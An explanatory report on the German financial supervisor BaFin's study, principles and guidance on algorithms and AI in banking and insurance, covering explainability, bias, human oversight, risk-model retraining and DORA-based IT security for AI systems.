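# BaFin's principles and guidance on algorithms and AI in financial services

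## BaFin and its 2018 study on big data and artificial intelligence

The Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht (BaFin), or Federal Financial Supervisory Authority, is the German authority that supervises banks, insurers, investment funds and securities trading. Since 2018 it has published several papers on how these firms may use artificial intelligence (AI): a study in 2018, a set of principles in June 2021 and guidance on IT risk in December 2025. Since 29 July 2026 it has also enforced the EU's AI Act in the financial sector.

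Germany created BaFin on 1 May 2002 by merging its federal offices for banking, insurance and securities trading. Its main objective, according to BaFin's *Functions & history*, is a stable and properly working financial system that bank customers, policyholders and investors can trust. It monitors the solvency of firms and the fairness of markets, protects consumers as a group, and checks that firms guard against money laundering. BaFin answers to the Federal Ministry of Finance and is funded by fees and contributions from the firms it supervises. The European Central Bank has directly supervised the largest banks since November 2014, with BaFin staff working in its joint teams.

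The texts that govern these firms differ in legal force. A law, whether a German statute or an EU regulation, binds them directly. A circular creates no new duties. BaFin uses it to explain how it interprets the law and will apply it, which lawyers call its administrative practice. The best-known circular is MaRisk, the minimum requirements for risk management at banks. A court may disagree with a circular, but a bank that ignores one must expect objections at its next inspection. Non-binding guidance is advice on how to meet existing duties, and a firm may meet them in another way. The label does not always show how much weight a text carries. *BaFin Guidance Notice on planned reforms regarding managing directors*, a commentary on the legal blog PayTechLaw, rates the notices it discusses as very important because they reflect administrative practice.

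### The study and its subject

BaFin published the study *Big Data trifft auf künstliche Intelligenz* ("Big data meets artificial intelligence") on 15 June 2018 to start a discussion. According to its opening note, the study is speculative and its legal assessments do not describe administrative practice.

BaFin worked on the study with three partners. Felix Hufeld, BaFin's president at the time, described their roles in the BaFin interview *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The research institute Fraunhofer IAIS was in charge of the technology, the Boston Consulting Group contributed its knowledge of the markets, and Partnerschaft Deutschland, a publicly owned consultancy for public bodies, helped set up and manage the project.

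BaFin gave a simplified definition of AI as the combination of big data, sufficient computing resources and machine learning, in which a computer learns from existing data and applies the result to new data. Since the data and the method depend on each other, BaFin treated them as one phenomenon and called it BDAI, for "big data and artificial intelligence". The definition is loose because many older statistical methods also learn from large data sets. A later topic page, BaFin's *Big data, artificial intelligence and machine learning*, acknowledges that it draws no universal line between BDAI and other methods. BaFin therefore considers how complex the method and its data are, how much the firm's risk management relies on the output, and whether the firm built and runs the system itself.

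BaFin's 2018 study describes a market that has since changed. Banks and insurers were only beginning to use big data and artificial intelligence (BDAI), while securities trading, which had long used large data sets and algorithms, was well ahead. Frank Grund, then head of insurance supervision, said in the study that much of what insurers called AI looked more like a refinement of rule-based software.

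### Loans, money laundering and investment algorithms

One of the study's examples is automated loan decisions for small business customers. Instead of an employee analysing the applicant's balance sheet, an algorithm analyses the applicant's account history down to individual transactions, such as incoming dividends, reminder fees and returned direct debits, and computes a credit rating and a maximum loan. The algorithm can work with incomplete data, but when the data are limited, it assigns low confidence to its estimate and reduces the maximum loan by a safety margin. The applicant can then supply more data, which may raise or lower the rating.

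BaFin expected faster answers and earlier warnings of default, but also two kinds of harm. Applicants whose circumstances rarely occur in the data may be refused or face a more expensive manual process, with no adviser to whom they could explain why the figures are misleading. Errors also do more damage, because a single model repeats its mistake in every similar file, whereas loan officers differ in their judgement and so their mistakes vary. In 2018 banks still kept algorithms that keep learning by themselves out of live lending and ran them in test systems, as challengers to the simpler linear models.

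The study uses a thought experiment to explain the pressure to go further. Two lenders compete for the same applicants for consumer loans, of whom 3 per cent default within a year. Their prices differ only by the loss each expects, customers always take the lowest rate, and each lender rejects anyone whose chance of default it estimates at 10 per cent or more. The study measures a model's quality by its "area under the curve" (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both lenders start at 0.8625. One then moves to 0.87, a modest gain of the sort that switching from a linear method to a neural network can bring. Finally, both adjust their default estimates to what they have observed.

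| Stage | Lender with the old model: market share | Its defaults, expected / actual | Lender with the new model: market share | Its defaults, expected / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the old model | 46.0% | 1.50% / 1.50% | 46.0% | 1.50% / 1.50% |
| One lender improves | 29.5% | 2.11% / 3.14% | 63.8% | 1.24% / 0.85% |
| Both adjust | 11.9% | 1.61% / 2.11% | 81.4% | 1.58% / 1.50% |

The lender with the old model keeps mainly the customers whose risk it underestimates. Its past data no longer describe its current applicants, although nothing in its own system has changed. BaFin acknowledged that real borrowers switch lenders less readily, because marketing and loyalty also affect their choice. Even so, the example shows why a bank might accept a model that is much harder to explain for a small gain in accuracy.

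Money laundering checks also raise the problem of explanation. Banks must by law detect and report suspicious payments. Their software applied rules written by experts, such as thresholds for amounts or deviations from a customer's usual behaviour, and produced thousands of alerts a day. Staff had to review these by hand, though few deserved a closer look. With BDAI, the bank first turns transactions into variables, such as the ratio of cash deposits in the last 30 days to those in the last 360. An algorithm trained on earlier, well-founded reports looks for known patterns, and a second kind, which needs no labelled examples, looks for anomalies that nobody has yet described. Employees still investigate each case before the bank reports it. Early trials cut false alerts, according to BaFin. However, a wrongly suspected customer is worse off if the bank cannot reconstruct why the suspicion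 arose, and criminals might move to banks with weaker systems.

In the study's most extreme case of opacity, hedge funds, mostly in the United States, gave outside developers data, some of it encrypted, to write investment algorithms. The funds tested the algorithms automatically, invested with the most promising and paid their developers a share of the profit. One provider counted more than 190,000 algorithms. A fund manager may know an algorithm only by its test results, and so cannot directly judge its economic risks or repair it when it fails. The developer may be anonymous and, because of the encryption, may not know that the work concerns finance.

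### Responsibility and explanation

BaFin framed its conclusions as open questions and asked for comments. BaFin's *Consultation on BDAI report* (2018), published on 16 July, gave respondents until 30 September. The 31 respondents were industry associations, individual firms, national and international authorities, and academics. BaFin summarised their replies in early 2019 in an article with the study's English title, *Big data meets artificial intelligence* (2019). It withheld names and gave a single firm's reply the same weight as an association's. Readers can therefore see the disagreements, but not whether they were between industry and academics or within the industry.

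BaFin held, with little dispute, that the management of any firm it supervises is as responsible for automated decisions as for human ones. *Supervision and Regulation in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) derives this rule from section 25a of the German Banking Act, which requires a proper business organisation and makes the management board responsible for it. Algorithms must fit into that organisation, just as employees must.

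Banks traditionally have two people check an important decision. Raimund Röseler, then BaFin's head of banking supervision, asked how that rule could apply when no one looks at a transaction. The study suggested that a second algorithm could check the first, much as several independent systems measure an aircraft's speed. Most respondents thought the existing rules were sufficient and wanted only guidance on how to interpret them. Others favoured revising the rules in the medium term so that separate systems, trained by different methods and perhaps on different data, would check each other.

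Explainability was more divisive. BaFin announced that it would not accept any model that a firm presented as an inexplicable "black box", whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose reasoning is not. This requirement is less demanding than it sounds because BaFin and Fraunhofer IAIS distinguished transparency from explainability. Transparency means that the behaviour of the whole system can be understood, which is often impossible for complex models. Explainability means that the firm can identify the main factors behind a particular decision. A method called LIME does this by building a simple model that imitates the complex one only for the case in question and similar ones.

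Some respondents thought that explaining decisions was in a firm's own interest, because customers ask for reasons and need them to correct wrong data. Others replied that nobody can trace in detail the decisions of deep learning, the most complex form of machine learning, and that requiring explanations would put banks at a disadvantage against technology companies that are not supervised. They wanted BaFin to look at results instead, above all at how accurate and stable a model's forecasts are.

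The distinction between transparency and explainability answers part of this objection. It does not settle how far a simple imitation of a model can be trusted, so some respondents asked for a minimum standard of fidelity to the original. BaFin has since softened its 2018 position, acknowledging on its topic page that such methods are themselves models with assumptions and weaknesses, and that better predictions may justify a black box despite a potentially greater model risk.

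In the interview that closes the 2019 article, Hufeld said that people must be able to intervene in an automated process and switch it off. But he said BaFin would let the industry develop good practice before considering whether to derive standards from it.

### Dependence on data and platform providers

The study also dealt with companies that BaFin did not supervise. A large technology company could enter finance and, with its existing customers, soon become systemically important, meaning that its failure would endanger the financial system. It could also become systemically important indirectly, by selling data, models or infrastructure to many banks and insurers. An error at the provider would then affect all of them at once, and firms that use the same algorithm may sell the same assets at the same time.

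Before the financial crisis, banks across the market valued bundles of debt with copula models, which link separate probabilities. The weaknesses of these models came to light only in the crisis. BaFin contrasted this precedent with fund managers, who have long shared commercial risk models without visible disruption because they use them in different ways. A common supplier is therefore a danger mainly when its customers also draw the same conclusions.

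Respondents split over whether to redefine systemic importance. Opponents called it premature and suggested that having more providers might even reduce dependence on individual banks and insurers. Supporters wanted supervisors to measure how closely firms, including technology companies, are connected, and a few saw a case for a new round of the Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital. Some doubted that the usual remedy, additional capital, would help if an IT provider failed, and preferred minimum technical standards. Hufeld concluded that supervisors would increasingly have to look at whole chains of companies. For technology companies that sell no financial services, Hufeld wanted a direct mandate over some activities but did not ask for general supervision.

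### Discrimination and access

With more data, a firm can divide its customers into smaller groups and set terms for each. An algorithm may then discriminate even if it isn't given any forbidden characteristic. Private health insurers in the EU, for example, may not differentiate by sex, but an algorithm can do so indirectly by using details of a person's life that correlate with sex. BaFin expected firms to check both the design of the algorithm and its results. It also feared that people who do not wish to share data might lose access to affordable loans or insurance, and that firms might charge each customer the most they would pay.

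Most respondents thought competition would prevent such pricing, but others pointed out that a few online platforms already dominate. On discrimination, several insisted that a firm can rule out the influence of a characteristic only if it has recorded it. Testing for bias may therefore require data that privacy rules encourage firms not to collect.

The replies also did not yield a usable definition of freedom from discrimination. According to BaFin's summary, it exists where two groups are equally likely to obtain a contract on the same terms or, "in other words", where customers with the same risk pay the same price. These are different tests, because if one group carries more risk on average, an insurer that charges equal prices for equal risk will still offer that group worse terms overall. One respondent wanted the state to monitor all BDAI algorithms, while others considered existing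 law strict enough for insurance. Hufeld raised the more basic question of how much better a risk estimate must become to justify collecting more data, which BaFin left to a wider public debate.

### No general approval of algorithms

Consumer advocates, politicians and industry representatives had been urging BaFin to approve algorithms before firms used them. Approval appealed to firms because it offered legal certainty, especially for software from outside suppliers. In spring 2020, BaFin declined to approve algorithms in advance (BaFin 2020).

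BaFin's main reason for not giving algorithms general approval was that an algorithm has no fixed quality to certify. The same program may work well in one setting and fail in another, and its results depend on its data. BaFin therefore examines the whole decision-making process, from the data to the result, where it sees risk. Reviewing every algorithm would be unworkable, would slow innovation and would hold software to a stricter standard than people who do the same job. BaFin also had no legal basis for general approval.

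The exceptions are cases where a specific law requires BaFin's consent. Banks and insurers need it for internal models that calculate how much capital they must hold, a field in which BaFin later worked with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller in securities and derivatives markets, need it for the models they use to set collateral requirements. An error in either kind of model could threaten the firm and possibly the stability of the financial system. Even in these cases, BaFin judges only whether the model suits its purpose at that firm. High-frequency trading is a special case because the algorithm is part of the service for which the firm needs a licence.

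For everything else, the firm alone decides whether an algorithm is fit for use, and BaFin may object afterwards. In 2020, firms had no general duty to tell BaFin about such algorithms, only a few specific duties, such as the requirement that investment firms report algorithmic trading.

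## The 2021 principles for algorithms in decision-making

BaFin does not approve most algorithms in advance, so firms must judge for themselves what it might object to later. On 15 June 2021 BaFin gave them some help by publishing *Big data and artificial intelligence*, a 16-page paper of principles for decisions that rely on algorithms.

### Scope and status

BaFin calls the principles "preliminary ideas for minimum supervisory requirements". It wanted to discuss them with firms, academics and other authorities, but said supervised firms could already use them as guidance. The principles supplement existing rules and specify what those rules mean for algorithms. They exempt nobody from the law, and stricter laws or administrative practice take precedence. *Putting the human in the loop*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes them as non-binding. A firm that disregards them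 may still breach the binding duties behind them, such as the duty to have a proper business organisation.

The principles cover the whole decision-making process, from the source of the data to the business decision. They also apply where an algorithm only prepares a decision, for example by estimating a risk. Since AI has no clear boundary with traditional statistics, BaFin aimed the principles mainly at algorithms that combine three features:

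- They are very complex, which makes their results hard to check.
- Firms recalibrate them at short intervals, which means setting the model's parameters again from new data. This blurs the boundary between calibration and validation, the testing of whether a model does its job.
- They are highly automated, so one error can affect many decisions.

### Principles for the whole firm

Because senior management remains responsible for decisions that rely on algorithms, BaFin expects managers to have enough technical expertise. In 2017, BaFin had already made it easier for IT specialists to join the management of supervised firms. Compliance and internal audit also need staff who understand the technology, and reports must suit their readers, from the modeller to the board.

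Management must also adapt the firm's risk management. The firm should analyse and document how likely wrong decisions are and how much damage they could do. BaFin recommends a single framework for all of a firm's algorithms, because one algorithm may depend on another. If an outside provider runs the application, management must set out who monitors the provider. Security measures must account for "poisoning" attacks, in which someone changes the input data almost imperceptibly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since imposed binding rules on IT risk.

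One of BaFin's use cases is a motor insurer that adjusts premiums to how customers drive. The insurer continuously collects data such as speed and location, and an algorithm uses them to calculate a discount or surcharge. The insurer must restrict access to the data, protect them from manipulation and secure the interfaces that transmit them. Outside cloud providers often help run these interfaces, so the insurer's duties extend to systems it does not own.

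The next principle is that firms must prevent bias, a term BaFin uses for any systematic distortion of results. *Künstliche Intelligenz, Bias und Versicherungen* (Pohlmann, Vossen and colleagues, 2022), an article on AI in insurance, defines bias more narrowly as a systematic prediction error. Bias can come from poor or insufficient data, or from a model that ignores a characteristic or gives it too much weight without good reason. It can also arise when the algorithm is right but employees consistently misread its results. BaFin wants firms to prevent bias because it leads to bad business decisions and can disadvantage whole groups of customers.

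A separate principle covers characteristics that the law forbids firms to use when they calculate risks and prices, as well as proxies for those characteristics. BaFin says firms should set up statistical checks to rule out discrimination. A model can predict claims well because it uses a prohibited characteristic, so its accuracy is not a defence.

### Developing an algorithm

A firm needs a data strategy that sets standards for data quality and quantity and secures a continuous supply. It must assign responsibility for carrying out the strategy. The firm should address data protection at the planning stage, and it must tell people how it uses their data where the law requires this. Results should be accurate and robust, and an independent third party should be able to reproduce them in a later test.

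Firms must document how they chose, calibrated and validated the model. BaFin acknowledges that these steps overlap, since a firm can often judge a model only after calibrating it and comparing it with others.

The first step contains BaFin's main rule on explainability. A firm must weigh any improvement in prediction against the added complexity, and give its reasons if it chooses a complex model. A lender that switched to a neural network for a gain as modest as the one in the 2018 study's example would have to explain why that gain justified a model that is harder to interpret and audit. BaFin does not ban complex models or set a minimum gain.

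A firm that saves its data, settings and program can usually reproduce a neural network's result, even if nobody can follow the calculation in detail. Giving reasons for a particular result is harder, but BaFin leaves room for firms to justify that disadvantage. The banking trade site BankingHub is therefore only partly right that neural networks can hardly meet BaFin's demand for traceability, and that this limits how complex a firm's AI can be. Four BaFin employees later went a little further in *AI at banks and insurers* (Albers, Fahrenwaldt and colleagues, 2024), saying that firms should prefer simple models where the results are comparable, partly because bias is easier to detect in them.

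How much explanation a firm needs also depends on who will use it. In another of BaFin's use cases, a bank rates companies by their financial figures and adds a machine-learning method that searches annual reports for revealing keywords. The bank normally combines the two results, but if they differ significantly, a credit analyst compares the machine's result with an independent expert assessment and decides. The analyst must therefore be able to see which keywords the algorithm used and how they affected the rating.

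A firm should validate every algorithm before using it. Someone who did not help build the model should carry out or at least review this first validation. The firm must also decide how often to repeat the validation and which events, such as an economic shock, a change in the law or a systematic change in the input data, require an extra round. The data must represent all relevant subgroups of the population to which the firm will apply the algorithm. For high-risk decisions, the firm should store the data used for calibration and validation. For less risky decisions, it may be enough to record how the firm selected the data and to keep summary statistics.

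These expectations now have more weight for some models. BaFin's *MaRisk vom 30.06.2026* (2026), the current version of its circular on risk management at banks, covers the methods banks use to measure whether their capital can absorb their risks. Banks must validate these methods before first use and at least every three years. Validation of complex methods must be independent of their development, except at small banks.

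### Using an algorithm

BaFin demands a "human in the loop", a person who takes a real part in a decision that an algorithm prepares. How much this person does depends on the importance and risk of the decision, but merely approving every result is not enough. For critical processes, BaFin also suggests a period in which people can still reverse the decision.

BaFin illustrates this with sanctions screening, in which banks compare payments and customers with lists of people and organisations under sanctions. In its example, two compliance employees used to make the comparison independently, and a third stepped in if they disagreed. An algorithm now replaces one of the first two, and the third employee's role is unchanged. The remaining employee assesses each case separately instead of reviewing the algorithm's result, so a disagreement can expose an error by either. This safeguard limits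 the savings, because a person still checks every case, and it works only if that person doesn't rely on the algorithm's result.

Where people do not check every case, BaFin suggests deciding in advance which results need closer attention. Its example is a process with three thresholds. In an illustration with invented numbers, a bank's algorithm produces 10,000 credit ratings, and the bank measures how far each differs from the rating given by its established method.

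| Size of the difference | Ratings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below the first threshold | 9,200 | The rating passes automatically |
| Above the first threshold | 600 | A person must approve the rating |
| Above the second threshold | 180 | A person must also check the input data, for example for outliers, before approval |
| Above the third threshold | 20 | The process stops and the bank validates the model |

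People therefore deal with 800 ratings, or 8 per cent. For the 20 most extreme, the bank may have to recalibrate the model or choose another. It can approve these ratings only after this review and any corrections. BaFin does not say where to set the thresholds. If each extreme case stopped the whole process and these cases were evenly spaced, the bank would have to stop every 500 ratings. It would then be tempted to raise the last threshold, which could let a faulty model run for longer.

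Such thresholds catch only results that look unusual. If the algorithm and the established method both underrate the same kind of company, their ratings agree and pass automatically. This is one reason BaFin also requires ongoing validation. Firms must keep testing whether an algorithm works, look for new risks and consider how several algorithms interact. Ideally, internal or external auditors then review these checks.

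Firms also need a fallback, at least for critical applications, because they may have to take an algorithm out of service after validation. The motor insurer, for example, could record driving data in another way or give customers a general discount until its system works again.

BaFin's fund management example leaves less to human judgement than the sanctions case. An algorithm rates shares, and the portfolio manager buys those with the best ratings. The manager reviews the portfolio every quarter and can change the factors in the model or their weights. This gives the manager control over the method, but BaFin does not explain in the example how buying the top-rated shares differs from approving the algorithm's choice.

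### Machine learning in risk models

In July 2021, a month after publishing the principles, BaFin opened a consultation with the Bundesbank on a narrower subject, through the paper *Machine learning in risk models*. The paper dealt with two parts of the capital rules for banks and insurers. Pillar 1 sets the minimum capital a firm must hold, which the firm may calculate with an internal model if supervisors approve it. Pillar 2 covers the firm's own risk management, whose models need no approval. The paper largely left out consumer protection and ethics.

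The supervisors again avoided defining machine learning. How closely they inspected a model would depend on its complexity and its importance to the firm, but not on whether the firm had built or bought it. GBIC, the joint committee of Germany's banking associations, later made a similar argument to the European Banking Authority, saying that machine learning is not inherently more complex than traditional methods and that the particular application is what matters. In support of this point, the German consultation paper notes that some established models at insurance groups need about as much computing power to calibrate as a neural network.

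On explainability, BaFin and the Bundesbank cared more about whether a model's behaviour is plausible than about whether people can follow every calculation. A complex model may overfit, meaning that it learns coincidences in its training data that do not hold elsewhere, and good test results can hide this. Firms should therefore test models on data not used for training, try extreme scenarios and compare the results with those of traditional methods.

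The two authorities summarised the replies in February 2022 in a paper with the same main title, *Machine learning in risk models*. Most respondents thought that firms need to explain only the final output, not every intermediate step. Some believed that explanation tools solved the black box problem, while others considered them no solution at all. One respondent had no objection to a black box if its output remained stable and verifiable. Another said that firms should never use one in a risk model without at least a basic explanation.

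Respondents largely agreed that the existing rules were sufficient. Their agreement is weak evidence, because they were banks, insurers, their associations, consultancies and technology companies, which had reason to oppose stricter rules. They also had little relevant experience, because firms hardly used machine learning in Pillar 1 models. Some used it only to challenge the results of a conventional model.

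The most difficult question was when retraining turns a model into a different one. Firms must report changes to Pillar 1 models and sometimes wait for approval, but they may carry out routine maintenance on their own. Recalibrating a conventional model usually changes the numbers in a fixed formula. For example, in models of the risk that a trading partner defaults, supervisors generally treat new probability distributions for the risk factors as maintenance.

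Retraining a neural network can change much more, including the number of its layers. Training also has no unique solution, and chance may affect which one it finds. A retrained model may therefore weigh its inputs quite differently even if the market has barely moved. BaFin and the Bundesbank thought this could count as a model change. They also feared that many small adjustments might add up to a new model that no supervisor had examined. They wanted to assess a firm's maintenance plans when first approving a model, and expected firms to justify frequent retraining. Adding risk factors would still count as a change, although it is harder to establish that factors have been added when the data include free text.

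Several respondents wanted to treat all training as maintenance. One proposed that only a change to the learning process itself, including how the firm selects among models, should count as a model change. This rule would be clear but would not address the supervisors' concern, since the same learning process can produce a very different model. Another suggestion was to monitor the output and require an explanation for any sudden jump, but this would miss a change in how the model reaches its results if the average results stayed the same. Insurers did not expect to retrain risk models more often than traditional ones, so the problem was less urgent than it appeared. BaFin and the Bundesbank left the definition open for further discussion.

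### Bias without a measure

The 2021 principle on bias is less precise than those on documentation or validation. BaFin first demands "no biased results" but later accepts that a firm may "at least mitigate" the risk. One can read the first statement as the aim and the second as the practical duty, but BaFin provides neither a measure of bias nor a limit on how much may remain. The law firm Taylor Wessing called BaFin's statement on bias vague and warned that the source of bias can be difficult to find.

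BaFin's later work on lending explains why firms cannot meet the strict version. *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023) reports that BaFin found only a few rating procedures that discriminated, for example by gender, and that these have since changed. The article gives neither the number of cases nor the test BaFin used. It also acknowledges that income and assets will always correlate to some extent with gender, origin and place of residence. Supervisory law requires lenders to consider a borrower's finances, so a ban on every variable that approximates a protected characteristic would conflict with it. Someone must therefore decide which variables are appropriate.

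Albers and colleagues still require firms to prevent unjustified discrimination, but describe the practical task as finding and mitigating its possible sources. They do not recommend a particular measure of fairness, because the available measures often conflict and none is sufficient alone. Explanation tools do not solve the problem either, since they can miss a protected characteristic that a model's decision depends on.

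Other organisations have begun to offer more specific guidance. DAV (2025), a report by Germany's actuarial association, recommends measures against bias for each stage of a data project. DIN's *Fairness von KI-Anwendungen im Finanzsektor* (2025), a specification from the German standards institute, applies fairness measures to sanctions screening and credit checks for small loans.

BaFin defends general principles on the grounds that the same business with the same risk should face the same rules, whatever technology a firm uses. An error in a car insurance discount does not justify the same scrutiny as an error in a bank's capital model. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) wanted much tighter control. In its reply to the 2018 study, vzbv (2018) proposed an approval procedure and continuous monitoring for algorithmic decision systems, with complete documentation of each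 step in a decision.

BaFin's argument is a good reason not to impose one limit on bias for every algorithm, but it is not a reason to let firms leave their own limits undefined. BaFin could have told each firm to choose a measure suited to the decision, justify the choice and record the results, much as it does when a firm chooses a complex model. This rule would apply equally to a neural network, a simple formula and a loan officer.

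## The 2025 guidance on AI and IT risk under DORA

The 2021 principles mostly concern the quality of an algorithm's decisions. BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*, published on 18 December 2025, advises firms on keeping the underlying technology secure and running. The 38-page paper covers ICT risk, which is the risk of failure, attack or data loss in information and communication technology. Its advice is non-binding, but most of it explains how firms can meet their binding duties under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

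DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), sets uniform rules on IT security for banks, insurers, investment firms and many other regulated financial firms. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, firms must be able to withstand, respond to and recover from any ICT disruption or threat. The law has applied directly in Germany since 17 January 2025. Bundesbank's *BAIT / DORA Supervisory requirements for IT and digital operational resilience* lists four main duties: managing ICT risk, reporting major incidents, testing resilience and managing the risk from outside providers. DORA also places critical ICT providers under EU-wide oversight, which gives supervisors part of the direct mandate over technology companies that Hufeld wanted in 2018. Much of the technical detail is in delegated regulations, especially the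 European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) on ICT risk management.

### AI as ordinary IT

BaFin takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act but uses only the part that describes the machine. In the guidance, an AI system is a combination of ICT assets (hardware and software) and infrastructure that contains a complex mathematical model. The model counts as software. AI systems are therefore a subset of the "network and information systems" that DORA covers, so DORA's existing duties apply to them.

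This approach largely avoids the problem of where statistics ends and AI begins, which troubled BaFin in 2018 and 2021. A firm must secure a simple formula and a neural network under the same law, so it matters less whether a system counts as AI. BaFin also argues that ICT risks come from how a system connects to a firm's other IT, not from its place in the business. The guidance therefore follows a system's life cycle from data collection to retirement.

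The business task still affects how much a firm must do. DORA requires measures in proportion to the risk and is strictest about critical or important functions, meaning activities whose failure would seriously harm the firm or its compliance with the law. An assistant that has no part in decisions and works under full human supervision needs fewer controls than a system that supports such a function.

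### Duties over the life cycle

BaFin mixes legal duties with practices that it calls useful, typical or proven. The table separates the two.

| Stage | What the law requires | What BaFin suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Management (DORA, Art. 5) | The management body has final responsibility for ICT risk, approves the resilience strategy and budget, and keeps its own knowledge up to date | An AI strategy that the management body approves |
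| Inventory (DORA, Art. 8) | The firm identifies, classifies and documents its ICT assets, including models and training data | Clear criteria for how critical each asset is |
| Testing (delegated regulation, Art. 16) | Tests match the importance of the business process, and the firm reviews source code before use | Simulated attacks, and stress tests with altered data or heavy load |
| Detection (DORA, Art. 10) | The firm has mechanisms to detect anomalies promptly | Complete logs of AI decisions, model versions and training data, depending on the risk and as far as privacy law allows |
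| Recovery (DORA, Arts. 11 and 12) | The firm has continuity and recovery plans, tests them at least once a year and makes backups | Regular copies of models and data sets |
| Incidents (DORA, Arts. 17 and 19) | The firm records ICT incidents and reports major ones to the authorities | A label for incidents that involve AI, and a detailed analysis of their causes |

The management body cannot pass its responsibility to the IT department or a supplier. Its members need enough training to understand and assess ICT risks. The firm must decide who is responsible for the use of AI output in decisions. Under Article 13, employees need knowledge that suits their tasks.

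An inventory is harder to keep for AI than for most software, because a firm can start using AI without noticing. An ordinary program becomes an AI system once it calls an outside model through an interface. The inventory must also show where training data come from, where the firm stores them and who is responsible for them. These records help the firm trace a suspicious data set, but they do not show that the data are accurate.

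Source-code review includes static tests, which examine the code without running it, and dynamic tests, which run it. A recital of the delegated regulation, reproduced by Springlex (2024), extends the review to software the firm acquires, including providers' proprietary software "where feasible". Reviewing the code of a commercial language model is often not feasible. Even full access to the code would reveal little about how the model will respond, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters set in training.

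The same rules apply to code whether a person or an AI assistant writes it. BaFin is particularly concerned that generated code may call AI functions the user doesn't know about. Static analysis can help find these calls. AI assistants also let employees outside the IT department build complex applications. DORA applies to these applications too, so a claims handler who writes a tool with an assistant's help needs the relevant skills, and the tool needs proper tests and documentation.

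Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is harder to treat as ordinary software. A test normally checks whether software does the job it was built for, but a large language model has no single job. According to BaFin, testers can either examine the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs, or ask it questions and have a person or a second model grade the answers. BaFin recommends separate tests for each use, since a model that summarises reports well may still be bad at answering customers.

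Changes to a system already in use typically go through an independent review and documented tests, with a fallback in case a change fails. A model counts as software, so retraining it is such a change. BaFin and the Bundesbank never settled when retraining turns a capital model into a different model, but this matters less for IT security because the firm must control the change either way.

Complete logs would let a firm tell which model version produced a result and from which data. For systems in critical or important functions, BaFin also suggests thresholds for detecting misbehaviour, similar to those in the 2021 principles.

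It is unclear which AI failures firms must report as incidents. An event counts as an ICT incident if it impairs the security of systems and harms data or services. Manipulated training data can clearly meet this definition. BaFin also says a firm's incident process should catch model errors, but it does not explain whether a model that predicts badly, without any breach of security, has caused an incident. Under the definition it probably has not, so a lender could have a serious problem with its credit model and no duty under DORA to report it.

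When a firm retires a system, BaFin advises it to delete the model irretrievably and deactivate old versions so that nobody can misuse them.

### Dependence on outside providers

Many AI systems cannot run without cloud services, and few firms could build a large language model themselves. Article 28 of DORA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, makes a firm that buys ICT services "fully responsible" for its legal obligations at all times. The firm must therefore control services it doesn't own and often cannot inspect.

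Before signing a contract with a provider, the firm must assess the risks of the arrangement, check that the provider is suitable and look for conflicts of interest. BaFin adds that the assessment should cover later changes to the model, even if the provider makes all of them, and the risk of data leaking to the provider. Providers must meet appropriate information security standards. When choosing a provider to support a critical or important function, the firm must consider whether providers meet the most up-to-date and highest standards.

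A provider may rely on others, for example for graphics processors, specialised software libraries or security services. The contract must state whether and on what conditions the provider may use subcontractors, and where they process data. For critical or important functions, the firm must also assess how a long chain of subcontractors could affect it. Both the firm and BaFin need a right to audit the provider, and this right should extend down the chain. An auditor could then examine the AI system's logs, the provider's training environment and its security measures.

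Firms also need an exit plan for critical or important functions, so that they can keep operating or move promptly if the provider fails or breaks the rules. Before signing, firms should check which formats they can use to export their models, training data and settings. They should regularly store copies somewhere independent of the provider, and they must test their plans against events such as a cloud failure. BaFin warns that a provider's proprietary AI features can make moving slower and more expensive.

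The advice on exporting models suits a firm that has trained its own model in a rented data centre. A firm that rents access to a provider's proprietary model usually cannot take the model with it when it leaves the provider. It can save its own documents, instructions and test questions, but must use them with a different model that may answer differently. A realistic exit plan would therefore include a second model that the firm has already tested for the same task.

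A provider may also replace or retrain a model without notice while the firm continues to use it under the same name, so the firm's earlier test results no longer apply to the system in use. BaFin identifies this as a difficulty for testing but offers only partial remedies, such as involving the manufacturer in tests and obtaining evidence that the manufacturer has carried them out. A firm could detect some changes after they occur by repeating a fixed set of test questions. A contract requiring the provider to give notice and time to test the new version would protect the firm better, although a small bank may lack the bargaining power to obtain one. Changes pose a risk for IT in general. According to PwC Legal, BaFin's risk report for 2026 links frequent ICT incidents to changes and updates.

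Even a firm with a good contract remains exposed if most of the market uses the same supplier. If that supplier failed, an exit plan would be of limited use because many firms would try to move to the same few alternatives at once. BaFin's guidance mentions dependence on a few providers but concentrates on what each firm can do. BaFin addresses the market-wide risk separately. JD Supra's *Regulatory Monitoring* (2026) reports that market concentration from ICT outsourcing is one of BaFin's six main risks for 2026.

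### The AI assistant in three set-ups

BaFin applies its advice to a fictional financial firm that wants an assistant based on a large language model to help employees write texts, emails and presentations. The example reflects common practice. BaFin had found in an earlier risk report, *Digitalisation*, that firms used large language models mainly as assistants, for example as internal chatbots.

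The firm can run the assistant in three ways. Two of them involve a "tenant", the part of a cloud service reserved for one customer.

| Set-up | Where the data flow | Main risk | Suggested safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm runs the model on its own hardware | Only through the firm's own systems | The firm carries every risk of development, operation and maintenance, and may lack skilled staff | Tight access controls, continual updates and regular reviews of computing capacity |
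| The firm runs the model in its own cloud tenant | Through the cloud, but only within the tenant | Dependence on the model's operator, unless the model is open source | Models from several providers and early planning of capacity |
| The firm uses a model outside its tenant | Out of the tenant to the model's provider | Data reach the provider | Contract terms, limits on uploads, a filter for confidential inputs and access only to less sensitive data |

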